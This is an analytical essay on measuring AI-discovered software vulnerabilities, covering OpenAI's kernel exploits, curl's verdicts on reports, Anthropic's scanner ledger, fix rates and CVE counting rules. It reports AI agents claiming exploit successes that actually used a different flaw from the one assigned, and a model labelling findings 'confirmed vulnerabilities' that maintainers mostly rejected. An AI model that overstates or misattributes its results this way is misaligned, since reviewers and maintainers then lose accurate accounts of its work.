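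Some of the 584 failures were real bugs. A real flaw may need a device that the virtual machine lacks, or two events that rarely happen in the right order. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that just 3% of the remaining findings came from incorrect analysis by the model. It is unclear whether that means 3% of the 584 failures, or about 18 candidates, or 3% of all 2,308, or about 69. Either way, OpenAI apparently believes that most of the failures were real bugs that its agents couldn't trigger. That is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody has demonstrated these candidates.

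There were 555 fewer root exploits than reproduced candidates, for several reasons. Exploit-writing agents worked only on the most promising bugs, on machines with the standard protections of an ordinary Linux system switched on. They also produced 291 proofs of concept for information leaks, which are vulnerabilities that reveal data the kernel should keep secret but don't give anyone root access. If each leak and each root exploit came from a different candidate, 264 reproduced bugs led to neither. Some were presumably harmless, and others may have been too hard to exploit or never attempted.

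A working exploit is strong proof, but demanding one excludes many real flaws. Microsoft's researchers also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. Their 59 reports led to 38 merged fixes, but they demonstrated only eight root exploits (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). If each exploit used one flaw, requiring a root exploit would have excluded the bugs behind at least 30 of the 38 fixes.

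In the last row of OpenAI's table, the count drops from 1,169 to 948 because 221 exploits relied on the same flaw as another exploit already counted, under whatever rule OpenAI used to decide that two flaws are the same. None of the 221 was removed for failing.

The 948 flaws equal 41% of the 2,308 candidates, but that isn't the search's precision, because the candidates include duplicates, while the flaws exclude duplicates, information leaks and every real bug that didn't lead to root. The 74.7% that agents reproduced is closer to a precision figure, but it includes some bugs that may have no security effect and leaves out real ones that the agents failed to trigger.

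The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits (the charge for using the model). OpenAI reports an average of $1,279 per exploit, but that figure comes from dividing the total by the 948 distinct flaws. Dividing by the 1,169 exploits gives $1,038. Both averages include spending on candidates that failed, but not the wages of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its results.

An exploit also proves only that the attack works on the system where someone ran it. OpenAI's October machines ran an ordinary desktop version of Linux. The company then tried its pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for breaking into a hardened kernel with less code exposed to attack. The agents produced 21 root exploits there in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,568 each. Hardening therefore did not raise the cost per exploit by much, though the smaller budget makes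 the comparison rough. OpenAI's estimate that the 21 exploits would earn about $1.5 million depends on Google accepting them all.

### Exploits that used the wrong flaw

In an early run, OpenAI's exploit-writing agents reported 200 successes. Human reviewers found that in 20 of them, the agent had reached root through a different zero-day from the one it was working on.

All 200 exploits gave an ordinary user root access, so a check of the account would have correctly passed every one. But for the 20, success was not evidence about the candidate under test, which might have been harmless. If nobody had noticed, the maintainers could have received a description and a patch for the wrong code, while the flaw that gave root access stayed open. The total could also have been wrong, because if another agent was already working on the flaw the exploit used, one vulnerability would have been counted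 as two.

OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw. One way to check this is to repair only that flaw and run the exploit again. If the exploit still reaches root, it must have another way to do so. If it fails, the result is less conclusive, because a patch can stop an exploit by accident, for instance by changing the timing it depends on.

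At the same 10% error rate, about 117 of the 1,169 exploits in the October run would have been credited to the wrong flaw. The reviewers noticed a mistake that the automatic test could not detect, so it is useful to have people read a sample of results that pass such a test.

### Human review and the MDASH pilot

OpenAI says its security researchers review every exploit, patch and proposed severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. Human reviewers can notice that a supposed flaw is documented behaviour, that a test program misuses a library, or that an attack requires privileges no attacker would have. But they get tired, may accept a well-written explanation without following every step, and may skip the review entirely when the queue is long.

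Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) describes a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery. Nearly half of the security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees said they close or deprioritise findings without fully verifying them, because they lack the time. Among these teams, 57% said at least three quarters of the findings they did check were real. If the unchecked findings are similar, these teams are setting aside many real flaws. The survey is self-reported and covers companies' own backlogs, so the figures may not apply to the specialists whom AI developers employ.

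GitHub and Microsoft tried having people do more work before reporting a bug, in a pilot that also used the codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, say the pilot began with thousands of raw findings and ended with 99 private reports, which people checked before sending them to six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than one raw finding in twenty became a report.

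商傳媒 reports that Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, six projects chosen from a list of those a GitHub fund supports. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand that the problems were real and worked out a specific fix for each, spending about two days on each project.

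Many of the raw findings that didn't become reports may have been duplicates or bugs with no security effect, rather than false. The seven researchers also probably didn't examine each finding closely. Even if all seven worked full-time for both days on every project, they had 84 working days, or about 670 hours. That is 20 minutes for each of the 2,000 findings, which leaves little time for writing fixes. The earlier steps had probably removed most of the findings, so no expert would have seen any real flaws discarded there.

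Divided among the 99 reports instead, the same 670 hours come to at most seven hours of expert work per report. That is a lot, but it saved the maintainers some work, and the ImageMagick maintainer said reports with a checked fix made the work much faster. By 15 November the projects had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in an official release. A Netty maintainer said finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended entirely on the limited time maintainers have.

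## What a maintainer's confirmation or fix proves

The 55 fixes in GitHub and Microsoft's pilot show that maintainers thought 55 pieces of code needed changing. This is good evidence that the faults were real, but weaker evidence that each one was a vulnerability, because maintainers also fix ordinary bugs and don't always record whether a fix was related to security. The other 44 reports might include false alarms, or serious flaws that nobody has had time to repair.

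### What can happen to a report

| Outcome | What it shows | Does it belong in a count of confirmed vulnerabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a vulnerability | The maintainer agrees that an attacker could cross a security boundary | Yes |
| Fixed as an ordinary bug | The code did something its developers did not want | No, only in a count of confirmed bugs |
| Rejected | The behaviour does not occur, or the developers intend or accept it | No |
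| Unanswered | Nothing about the flaw | No, but it is not a false positive either |
| Silently patched | The current code no longer has the flaw | Only if someone checks that the old code was vulnerable |

Published figures often combine accepted vulnerabilities with ordinary bug fixes. Lbath and colleagues count a discovery as correct when the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms a real vulnerability. Yet one result they cite as expert-level is that maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, a research agent. Some or all of those bugs may have been harmless. Their definition also accepts an outside firm's confirmation, so a finding can count as correct before the maintainer has read it.

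A maintainer may reject a report because the finder invented a crash, or because the finder described the program's behaviour accurately but didn't notice that the documentation warns about it. A model that makes the second mistake can read code but has misjudged what the software is supposed to do.

Silent patches are the hardest outcome for outsiders to interpret. The maintainer may have acted on the report or on somebody else's, or rewritten the code for another reason. In September 2026, Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data vendor VulnCheck, found 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

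curl now makes its verdicts fairly easy to check. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains the labels that the team puts on reports in its public tracker. A new report with a possible security angle gets a label asking for an assessment, and anyone can comment. The team then replaces it with "low", "medium" or "none". The last label covers flaws with no security risk and flaws whose risk the team considers too small to rate as low.

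### Why the maintainer's verdict carries weight

Whether a flaw crosses a security boundary depends on where the maintainers have set that boundary. Garrity lists questions that maintainers are well placed to answer, such as whether anyone can reach the flawed component and whether the problem lies outside what the project promises to protect. An outside security firm can read the same documentation, but is less likely to know why the developers accepted a particular risk. Maintainers also gain nothing when an AI company's count of discovered vulnerabilities goes up.

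The first dispute over a CVE identifier since curl became a numbering authority depended on knowing how an attacker could exploit a bug. In late 2025 someone reported a mistake in how curl checks certificates. A website's certificate can cover every name that ends in, say, example.com, and curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for a name that began with a dot. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* explains that the internet's naming system does not allow these names, so an attacker would mostly need access to the victim's own machine to exploit the mistake. The team fixed it on 8 December and added tests, but decided that the risk was too small for a CVE identifier.

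The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees curl as a numbering authority. In June 2026, after reviewing material from both sides, MITRE agreed with curl that the reported issue was a bug and not a vulnerability. The report would therefore count as a fix but not as a vulnerability, even though the bug was in code whose whole purpose is security.

### Why a verdict can mislead

MITRE's review was useful because maintainers have some stake in the verdict. Accepting a vulnerability can hurt their software's reputation, and it brings them more work. Stenberg admitted in May 2026 that he can't help taking criticism of curl personally. curl publishes the reports it rejects, so outsiders can look for rejections that seem too convenient, but many projects don't.

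Maintainers are also short of time. By May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg (2026) says in the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing each one takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. A tired reviewer may dismiss a real flaw or accept a persuasive explanation without testing it.

Sometimes nobody reads the report. curl's maintainers took July 2026 off from vulnerability reports and closed the submission form. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg recalls that one report reached his private email anyway and that he ignored it, so his silence is not evidence for or against the flaw being real.

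The standard for accepting a flaw can change too. In October Stenberg wrote that he aimed to decline more reports of flaws that hurt no actual users. Models had begun to find strange sequences of options that produce unexpected results but no application is likely to use. He also argues that each CVE identifier creates work for security teams around the world, because curl has around thirty billion installations. curl can't dismiss every minor flaw, since a reporter can appeal and someone else may then issue the identifier. Still, a report that received a "low" rating in spring might have received no rating in autumn, even if the model that wrote it hadn't changed.

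A fix doesn't prove that the reported bug was a vulnerability. A maintainer may merge a harmless change as a courtesy, or because accepting a patch takes less time than arguing about it. More often the fix is for a real bug with no security effect. By May 2026, reports from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Stenberg thought that probably a dozen or more of the findings had become published vulnerabilities, which is roughly one for every twenty fixes.

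### curl's reports from 2025 to spring 2026

In its first six years, curl's bug bounty, which paid people who reported vulnerabilities, received 520 reports. Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 78 confirmed vulnerabilities (15%) and another 104 reports of bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The team had marked only 11 reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless text generated by a model.

In 2025 the confirmed share fell to about 5%. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, complained that AI slop was hurting and exhausting the team. In one example from his later slides, the supposedly flawed function did not exist, the crash had not happened, and the debugger output was made up. AI wasn't the only cause of the decline, though. Stenberg's review of 2025 says reports with no obvious sign of AI had also become much worse, while the total volume rose.

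In the same year, other people ran AI analysers from ZeroPath and AISLE on the same code, and the resulting bug reports led to several hundred fixes. The 5% therefore measures what strangers, many of them hoping for money, chose to send, not what language models could do in 2025.

At the end of January 2026, curl announced that it would stop paying for reports, and the bounty closed on 1 February. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, then back on 1 March, so it's hard to separate the effect of ending payments from the effect of moving. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 13 March that the amount of slop might have dropped but that it was too early to draw conclusions.

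The reports then improved sharply. Stenberg (2026) began his account in *High-Quality Chaos*, an April post, with "No more AI slop". In May he described the quality as "way higher than ever before", when reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Better models probably explain much of this, since ending the bounty would discourage careless reporters but wouldn't make the remaining ones better at finding flaws.

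Confirmed vulnerabilities in curl rose even faster than reports. The project published nine CVEs in 2025. The running totals in its release notes, plus the 22 flaws fixed in the October release, imply about 67 security fixes between January and mid-October 2026. If reports stayed at about double the 2025 rate, the confirmed share of reports would be about 24%, compared with 15% over the first six years of the bug bounty. This is a loose estimate, because report volume may have changed after May and not every flaw comes from an outside report.

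### Five findings from Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing by giving selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never got it, and someone else eventually ran the model on curl for him. The report reached the curl team on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities".

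According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the curl team spent some hours reviewing the five findings and confirmed one as a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. It classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

The model had "confirmed" the findings by rereading the source. According to the report's note on method, the main session rechecked every candidate this way before recording it. Rereading can catch a misread line of code, but it probably won't catch a misunderstanding of how curl is meant to behave, unless the model also compares the behaviour with the documentation.

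Five findings are too few to measure the model's precision well. If they were a random sample of its findings, a result of one in five would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. Mythos did better at finding bugs in general. The report described about twenty in all, and Stenberg saw barely any false alarms among them.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing" because he saw no evidence that it was much better than the AI tools curl had already used. Those tools had led to more fixes, but he acknowledged that they were used first, when there were easier bugs to find. curl was an unusually hard target by the time Mythos scanned it.

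The curl release that followed Mythos's scan fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Most of the others were presumably in the code that Mythos had scanned. The maintainers' verdict on the five findings could not show that these vulnerabilities existed, because maintainers can only judge what a finder sends them.

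### Forty-five reports from Anthropic's scanner

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and triage the findings themselves. This shifts the job of removing false positives from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers.

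curl received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, gives the position when 34 were public. The team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity, and had nine still to assess. The confirmed share was 18% of the 34, or 24% of the 25 that the team had decided.

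A scanner can find a real bug that a maintainer judges "not a vulnerability" because it has no security effect. Many of the 19 may have been such bugs, since Stenberg had written in his October slides that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

Between 24% and 100% of the 25 decided reports could therefore have described a real fault, depending on how many of the 19 were bugs. A reader told only that maintainers "confirmed" some percentage of a system's findings needs to know whether the author counted vulnerabilities or bugs.

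VulnCheck argues that curl's verdicts cast doubt on Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that rate covers findings that outside firms reviewed, and those findings weren't a random sample. Different definitions could also explain part of the gap, since the firms may be accepting findings that a maintainer would fix as ordinary bugs. One project's verdicts can't establish whether they do, and a project with a broader definition of a vulnerability might have accepted more of the reports.

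The confirmed share also leaves out the scanner's best result on curl, a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading data to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the flaw on 15 September. The curl team confirmed it within hours, rated it high severity, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg wrote in the release announcement that curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. The flaw can't be one of the six confirmed vulnerabilities among the 34 reports, because the team rated all six low.

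### wolfSSL's 97%

wolfSSL's 97% and curl's 5% are the two ends of the range of confirmed shares that Lbath and colleagues report. The comparison does not hold constant who sent the reports or what counted as confirmed, so the gap of 92 percentage points can't be attributed to the AI systems.

The definition of "confirmed" could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Over the first six years of curl's bounty, counting ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities would have raised the confirmed share only from 15% to 35%, and report quality fell in 2025. Who sends the reports probably matters more. An open bounty attracts anyone with a chatbot, whereas a few careful finders could easily have more than 90% of their reports confirmed.

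The type of software may also matter. A cryptography library has some precise requirements, such as rejecting forged certificates, and a failure to meet one is hard to dismiss as intended behaviour. Applications can combine curl's hundreds of options in ways nobody planned, so it is more debatable whether an odd result is a vulnerability.

### Comparing fix rates across programmes

When maintainers haven't published verdicts, researchers often count fixes instead. Lbath and colleagues compare programmes that send maintainers a few selected reports with programmes that send reports in bulk. They put OSS-Fuzz in a separate group because its testing is part of the projects' own workflow.

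| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Part of the owner's workflow* | | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | Within 90 days of the report (2021) |
| *Selected reports* | | | | |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% | February 2022 |
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% | October 2026 |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% | February 2026 |
| *Bulk reports* | | | | |
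| syzbot | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | Within 90 days of the report (2019–2023) |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | November 2026 |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | June 2025 |

Maintainers had fixed 58% to 94% of the selected reports and 5% to 26% of the bulk ones. Low fix rates for bulk reports predate discovery by language models. syzbot, an older system that automatically reports crashes a fuzzer finds in the Linux kernel, has about the same fix rate as Anthropic's reviewed findings.

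Lbath and colleagues warn that the way a report is sent can't by itself explain the difference in fix rates, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. The higher fix rate for selected reports therefore doesn't prove that they are better.

Differences in the age of reports can produce a gap this large even when two programmes have identical precision and equally diligent maintainers. If every report is valid and every maintainer takes exactly four months to fix a flaw, a programme that sent 100 reports a year ago now has a fix rate of 100%. One that sent 50 reports a year ago and 950 last month has a fix rate of 5%.

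Anthropic's programme has been growing in roughly this way. In September, Garrity counted 2,096 findings in its public ledger that Anthropic had reported but nobody had fixed. By 2 November there were 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so it may have reported some of the new ones earlier, but many were probably only weeks old. Since 2016, vendors working with the Zero Day Initiative, a long-running disclosure programme, have taken a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix, depending on the year. At that pace, most flaws reported in September would still be unfixed in November even if every report were correct.

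The fivefold gap between Anthropic's own two rows has the same problem. Outside review probably improves the reports by removing false positives and making the explanations clearer. But Anthropic sends its reviewers the findings that look most severe first, and maintainers tend to fix severe flaws sooner. The unreviewed reports also went in bulk to maintainers who had asked for everything, some of whom may have planned to work through them slowly.

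Maintainers' capacity varies just as widely. Project Zero often reports to large companies with paid security staff, while many of Anthropic's reports go to volunteers. If each of curl's 45 reports took one person a full day, the batch would take nine working weeks. Stenberg says a flaw is usually quick to fix once the team has confirmed it. Most of the delay comes before someone decides whether the report is real.

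VulnCheck ignores this delay when it calls 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings "a staggering failure". Anthropic's ledger and dashboard give conflicting totals of fixes, but both totals are a tiny share of the findings. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of those findings, so maintainers had no opportunity to act on the other 32,879. It is fair to cite the small number of fixes when criticising how little the programme had improved software security by November, but that number is very weak evidence about how many of the findings were false.

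XBOW's results on HackerOne show that a fix rate can greatly understate precision. Recipients had judged about 638 of its 886 closed reports (72%) genuine but had fixed only 130. Someone who treated the 12% fix rate as XBOW's precision would dismiss around 500 reports that recipients had accepted as genuine.

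## Duplicates, CVE identifiers and what counts as one vulnerability

A fix rate is one count divided by another, so it depends on what qualifies as a single flaw in each count. If a finder sends three reports about similar mistakes and the maintainer repairs them all with one patch, the finder can claim one fix or three without either claim being strictly false.

### One search, five totals

Suppose an AI agent tests an image library and saves 14 files that crash it. The maintainers trace the crashes to five mistakes. Three functions copy data from the file without checking its length, a fourth miscalculates how much memory a very large image needs, and a fifth uses memory after the library has freed it. The fifth mistake happens only when the user's own settings contain an odd value, so the maintainers treat it as an ordinary bug. They add the three length checks in one patch, fix each of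 the other two in its own patch, and publish one advisory with the next release.

| Unit of counting | Total | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 14 | Several files trigger the same mistake |
| Root causes | 5 | Each mistake in the code counts once |
| CVE identifiers | 4 | Someone could fix each mistake separately, but the ordinary bug gets no number |
| Patches | 3 | One patch adds all three length checks |
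| Advisories | 1 | One notice covers the whole release |

The agent's developer could put any of these totals in a headline. Four is the best count of the vulnerabilities the agent found, because it includes each one once and leaves out the ordinary bug.

Tracing 14 crashes to five root causes takes some work because the usual shortcut, grouping crashes by the line of code where the program stopped, can make one bug look like several. A single overflow can damage memory that several parts of the program use later, so the program may stop in different places.

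The shortcut can also merge unrelated bugs. Anthropic lists a flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, under the title "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file is part of the sanitizer and checks standard functions, such as those that copy memory. Any bug that overflows a block of memory through one of those functions can appear to crash there. Fixing one bug and rerunning every crashing input file is more reliable, because any input that still crashes must have another cause. OpenAI relied on some grouping of this kind to reduce 1,169 kernel exploits to 948 flaws.

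Anthropic's 37,966 candidates fall somewhere between the first two rows of the table. Anthropic counts them before any triage, so two of them can easily come from the same mistake.

### Who issues CVE identifiers

Each CVE numbering authority covers a defined set of products. Many authorities are companies or open-source projects that cover the software they make, as curl does. Others are bug bounty providers, national response teams and research groups.

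Under the CVE Program's rules, the authority whose remit best fits the software gets the first chance to issue a number. This is usually the maker. What happens if the maker won't issue one depends on whether the flaw is public:

- If the flaw is public and the maker declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether it is a vulnerability. If so, that body directs another authority to number it.
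- If the flaw is private and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute procedure, as the person who reported curl's certificate bug did.
- If the flaw is private and the maker accepts that it is a vulnerability but doesn't want to number it, the finder can ask an authority of last resort.

The software's maker therefore usually decides whether an AI system's finding gets a CVE number and how many numbers a group of findings gets. But a research authority can assign numbers to flaws it discovers in products that no other authority covers, as Google presumably did for the SQLite flaw CVE-2025-6965.

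### The rules for splitting and merging

NIST, the US standards agency, describes a decision in two steps. The issuer first decides whether a bug is a vulnerability, and then whether someone could fix it independently of other bugs. The CVE Program applies that second test to a range of awkward cases:

| Case | CVE identifiers |
|---|---|
| Two flaws that someone could fix separately | Two |
| A buffer overflow that happens only when a number overflows first | One |
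| Two flaws that may or may not be separately fixable | One |
| Two products that contain the same flawed code | One, which both share |
| Two products with the same mistake in separately written code | One each |
| Two products that may or may not share the code | One each |
| A standard that nobody can implement safely | One for all products |
| A fix that leaves part of the flaw open | Either a new one or the old one |

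Suppose an agent finds a flaw in a compression library that 50 products have copied into their own code. It could send 50 reports and prompt 50 patches, but the flaw would get one CVE identifier. If 50 teams had each made the same mistake in code they wrote themselves, the 50 reports would result in 50 identifiers.

Most of these rules are recommendations, and the CVE Program expects issuers to judge for themselves what is independently fixable. The image library's maintainers might decide that the three missing length checks are one repeated mistake and issue two identifiers in total instead of four, and an outsider would have trouble showing that they were wrong.

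The test has also changed. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed deciding how many identifiers to issue by independent fixes instead of vulnerability type. Totals from before and after that change may be in different units.

Some findings on Anthropic's public list don't match identifiers one to one. One finding in the operating system FreeBSD has two CVE identifiers, and its title describes an attack that combines two flaws in different parts of the system. Three findings in FreeRDP have seven identifiers between them, four from CVE and three from GitHub advisories, which are notices that projects publish on GitHub under a separate numbering scheme.

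The same double counting affects the dashboard's total of 733 advisories, which Anthropic gets by adding 230 CVE records to 503 GitHub advisories. Anthropic acknowledges that one finding may have both, so quoting the total as 733 vulnerabilities would count some of them twice.

### The Linux kernel's broad numbering

The Linux kernel developers issue CVE identifiers for their own code very freely. On the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, they reason that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this often isn't evident when someone fixes it. Their numbering team, which they call "overly cautious", therefore assigns a CVE number to any bug fix it identifies as a possible security issue.

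The kernel team normally assigns a CVE identifier after the fix has reached a supported version of the kernel, and tracks the identifier by the code change that made the fix. The CVE Program recommends assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities rather than fixes, but the kernel team's practice comes close to counting fixes. If the image library's maintainers worked this way, they would probably issue three identifiers, one for each patch, including the patch for the ordinary bug.

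A kernel bug that a model finds is therefore quite likely to get a CVE identifier once someone fixes it, even if nobody has shown that it can do harm. A similar bug in curl probably wouldn't get one. The kernel developers warn users that many of the identifiers they assign don't matter to a given system, because each system uses only a small part of the kernel's code.

This practice can also make a kernel count temporarily too low. The 948 flaws that OpenAI reported finding don't add to the CVE total until their fixes reach a supported version, unless someone requests a number early. The team also admits that it sometimes misses fixes that should get a CVE number.

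### Bundles, withdrawn numbers and unnumbered fixes

Some vendors do the opposite and put many bugs under one CVE identifier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has for years issued single identifiers for groups of memory-safety bugs fixed in the same release. This means its developers don't have to work out whether each bug is exploitable, but a Firefox release can fix far more security bugs than it has CVE identifiers. If a model finds 30 memory bugs in Firefox and 30 in the Linux kernel, the Firefox bugs could get one identifier between them and the kernel bugs 30.

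CVE records can also change after publication. An issuer may reject a record because the flaw turned out not to be a vulnerability, because it already had another number, or because the issuer merged several records. The rejected record stays in the catalogue with an explanation. An issuer can also split one record into several. If someone challenges a record, the issuer may tag it as disputed, but it stays published. A careful count should therefore give the date of the data, exclude rejected records and mention any disputed ones.

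Many fixes never get a CVE identifier. Only about one in twenty of the fixes that AI analysers prompted in curl had led to a published vulnerability. Anthropic leaves it to maintainers whether to publish an advisory, and by 2 November it knew of 629 patches but only 230 CVE records, so most of the patched findings apparently had no CVE identifier of their own. Flaws that a company finds in its own online services may also lack identifiers, because the CVE Program doesn't allow them for vulnerabilities that nobody will make public.

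### When two finders report the same flaw

Security researchers call it a collision when two finders independently discover the same flaw. Each finder can honestly include the flaw in its own total, so adding up the totals of several AI developers would count it more than once.

The research organisation RAND estimated in a 2017 report, cited by Lbath and colleagues, that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else will find a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. A finder with 5,000 private reports would expect others to find about 70 of the same flaws in that time.

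RAND's estimate predates language models that find vulnerabilities, and several recent cases suggest it is now too low. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that three parties reported within six weeks in autumn 2026. Attackers were trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. According to VulnCheck, AISLE found a flaw in the cryptography library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public, which amounts to assuming that someone else will soon find it.

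The closest thing to a measurement of collisions is the 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 are among the 202 findings that the ledger marked as fixed in September, they make up 9% of those findings. This share is not directly comparable with RAND's 5.7%, because RAND's figure is a yearly rate and the 18 findings had waited for different lengths of time. Some of the 18 may also not be collisions, because a maintainer can remove a flaw by accident while rewriting code, and the published patch dates can be wrong (Anthropic has a procedure for correcting them).

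Garrity expects the problem to grow because Anthropic has found flaws much faster than it has reported them. This seems right. If a finding waits six months for a reviewer, other people have that long to find the same flaw, and many of them may be using similar models.

If developers published collisions, they could be used to estimate how many flaws a program contains. Suppose two teams search the same program independently. One finds 50 flaws, the other finds 40, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 20% of the first team's flaws, so its 40 finds may be about 20% of all the flaws in the program. That suggests a total of around 200, and a recall of 25% for the first team and 20% for the second. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find, and neither is likely when two teams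 use similar models. Both teams would tend to find the same easy flaws, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low.

### The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's ledger had two entries marked as duplicates on 8 September 2026 and roughly 1,660 after the update of 2 November. (VulnCheck gives 1,654 in its text and 1,670 in its table.) VulnCheck says the increase confirms its warning that others would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic held on to them.

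Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If a finding matches an issue that outsiders already knew about, Anthropic can mark it as withdrawn or record the overlap on the finding's own page. The 1,660 duplicates therefore show that Anthropic's system found some bugs more than once, but they can't be used to estimate how often outsiders had found a bug first.

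The ledger's 419 withdrawn entries include some findings that outsiders already knew about, retracted findings, and entries that Anthropic replaced after editing the details, so that total alone is not enough to calculate a collision rate.

VulnCheck calculates that 4.4% of Anthropic's findings are duplicates by dividing the number of duplicates by all 37,966 candidates. But only findings in the ledger can be labeled duplicates, and the ledger had 7,349 entries. Duplicates make up between 22% and 23% of those entries. If the candidates outside the ledger repeated earlier findings at the same rate, about 8,500 of the 37,966 would be repeats. The true rate could be higher, because most of the candidates outside the ledger have had less scrutiny.

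Anthropic says the November update lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of the findings it had reported to maintainers were duplicates of its other findings. Some maintainers must therefore have received the same bug from Anthropic more than once. The three totals were the numbers of reports sent to maintainers, reports maintainers had acknowledged, and reports sent without an outside firm's review. The total for reviewed reports did not fall, which suggests that the outside firms had caught most of the duplicates in the findings they reviewed.

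The correction makes the November figure of 5,087 reports more trustworthy than October's higher figure. It also shows that a developer can unintentionally overcount for months. Publishing a fingerprint of every reported finding doesn't prevent this, because two descriptions of the same bug have different fingerprints.

Duplicates don't lower Anthropic's true-positive rate, because the company counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms that the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it. The rate could therefore rise from 91.4% to 94.2% while the number of duplicates grew, which VulnCheck found odd. Suppose a system reports 100 findings, of which 90 are real, and each real flaw appears twice. Its true-positive rate is 90%, but it has found only 45 vulnerabilities. Likewise, the 6,009 findings that outside firms confirmed could represent noticeably fewer than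 6,009 vulnerabilities.

### The surge in CVE records

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, 2.3 times the 39,638 published in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

Few of these records mention AI. The researchers counted a record if its credits, or a list published by an AI laboratory or a vendor, named a language-model-based system or the organisation that runs it. They found 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.6% of that period's records, and growth in such records since 2025 accounts for 4% to 5% of the overall increase.

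The figure of 2,290 is a lower bound because most records don't list the tool used to find the flaw. Only 43% of the 2026 records credit any finder. If AI systems found the same share of the flaws in the other 57%, the total would be about 5,300. Even that could be far too low, since a person who finds a flaw with a chatbot will often be credited under their own name. The 2026 records credit 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never received one before. If AI tools had made the work easier, one would expect many newcomers, but the records don't show whether these newcomers used AI.

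There are good reasons to think AI contributed much more than 5% of the increase. Records became more numerous for all types of flaw, and roughly two in three of the biggest issuers published more of them. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, compared with at most 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Vendors always had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most from the new tools.

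But some of the increase could be due to changes in how issuers work. Six issuers account for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. The kernel team readily assigns CVE identifiers to bug fixes, so its total rises whenever developers fix more bugs or the team reviews more fixes. GitHub and VulnCheck assign identifiers for other people's software, and either could add thousands of records by covering flaws that previously had no identifier. A record's publication date also doesn't show when someone found the flaw.

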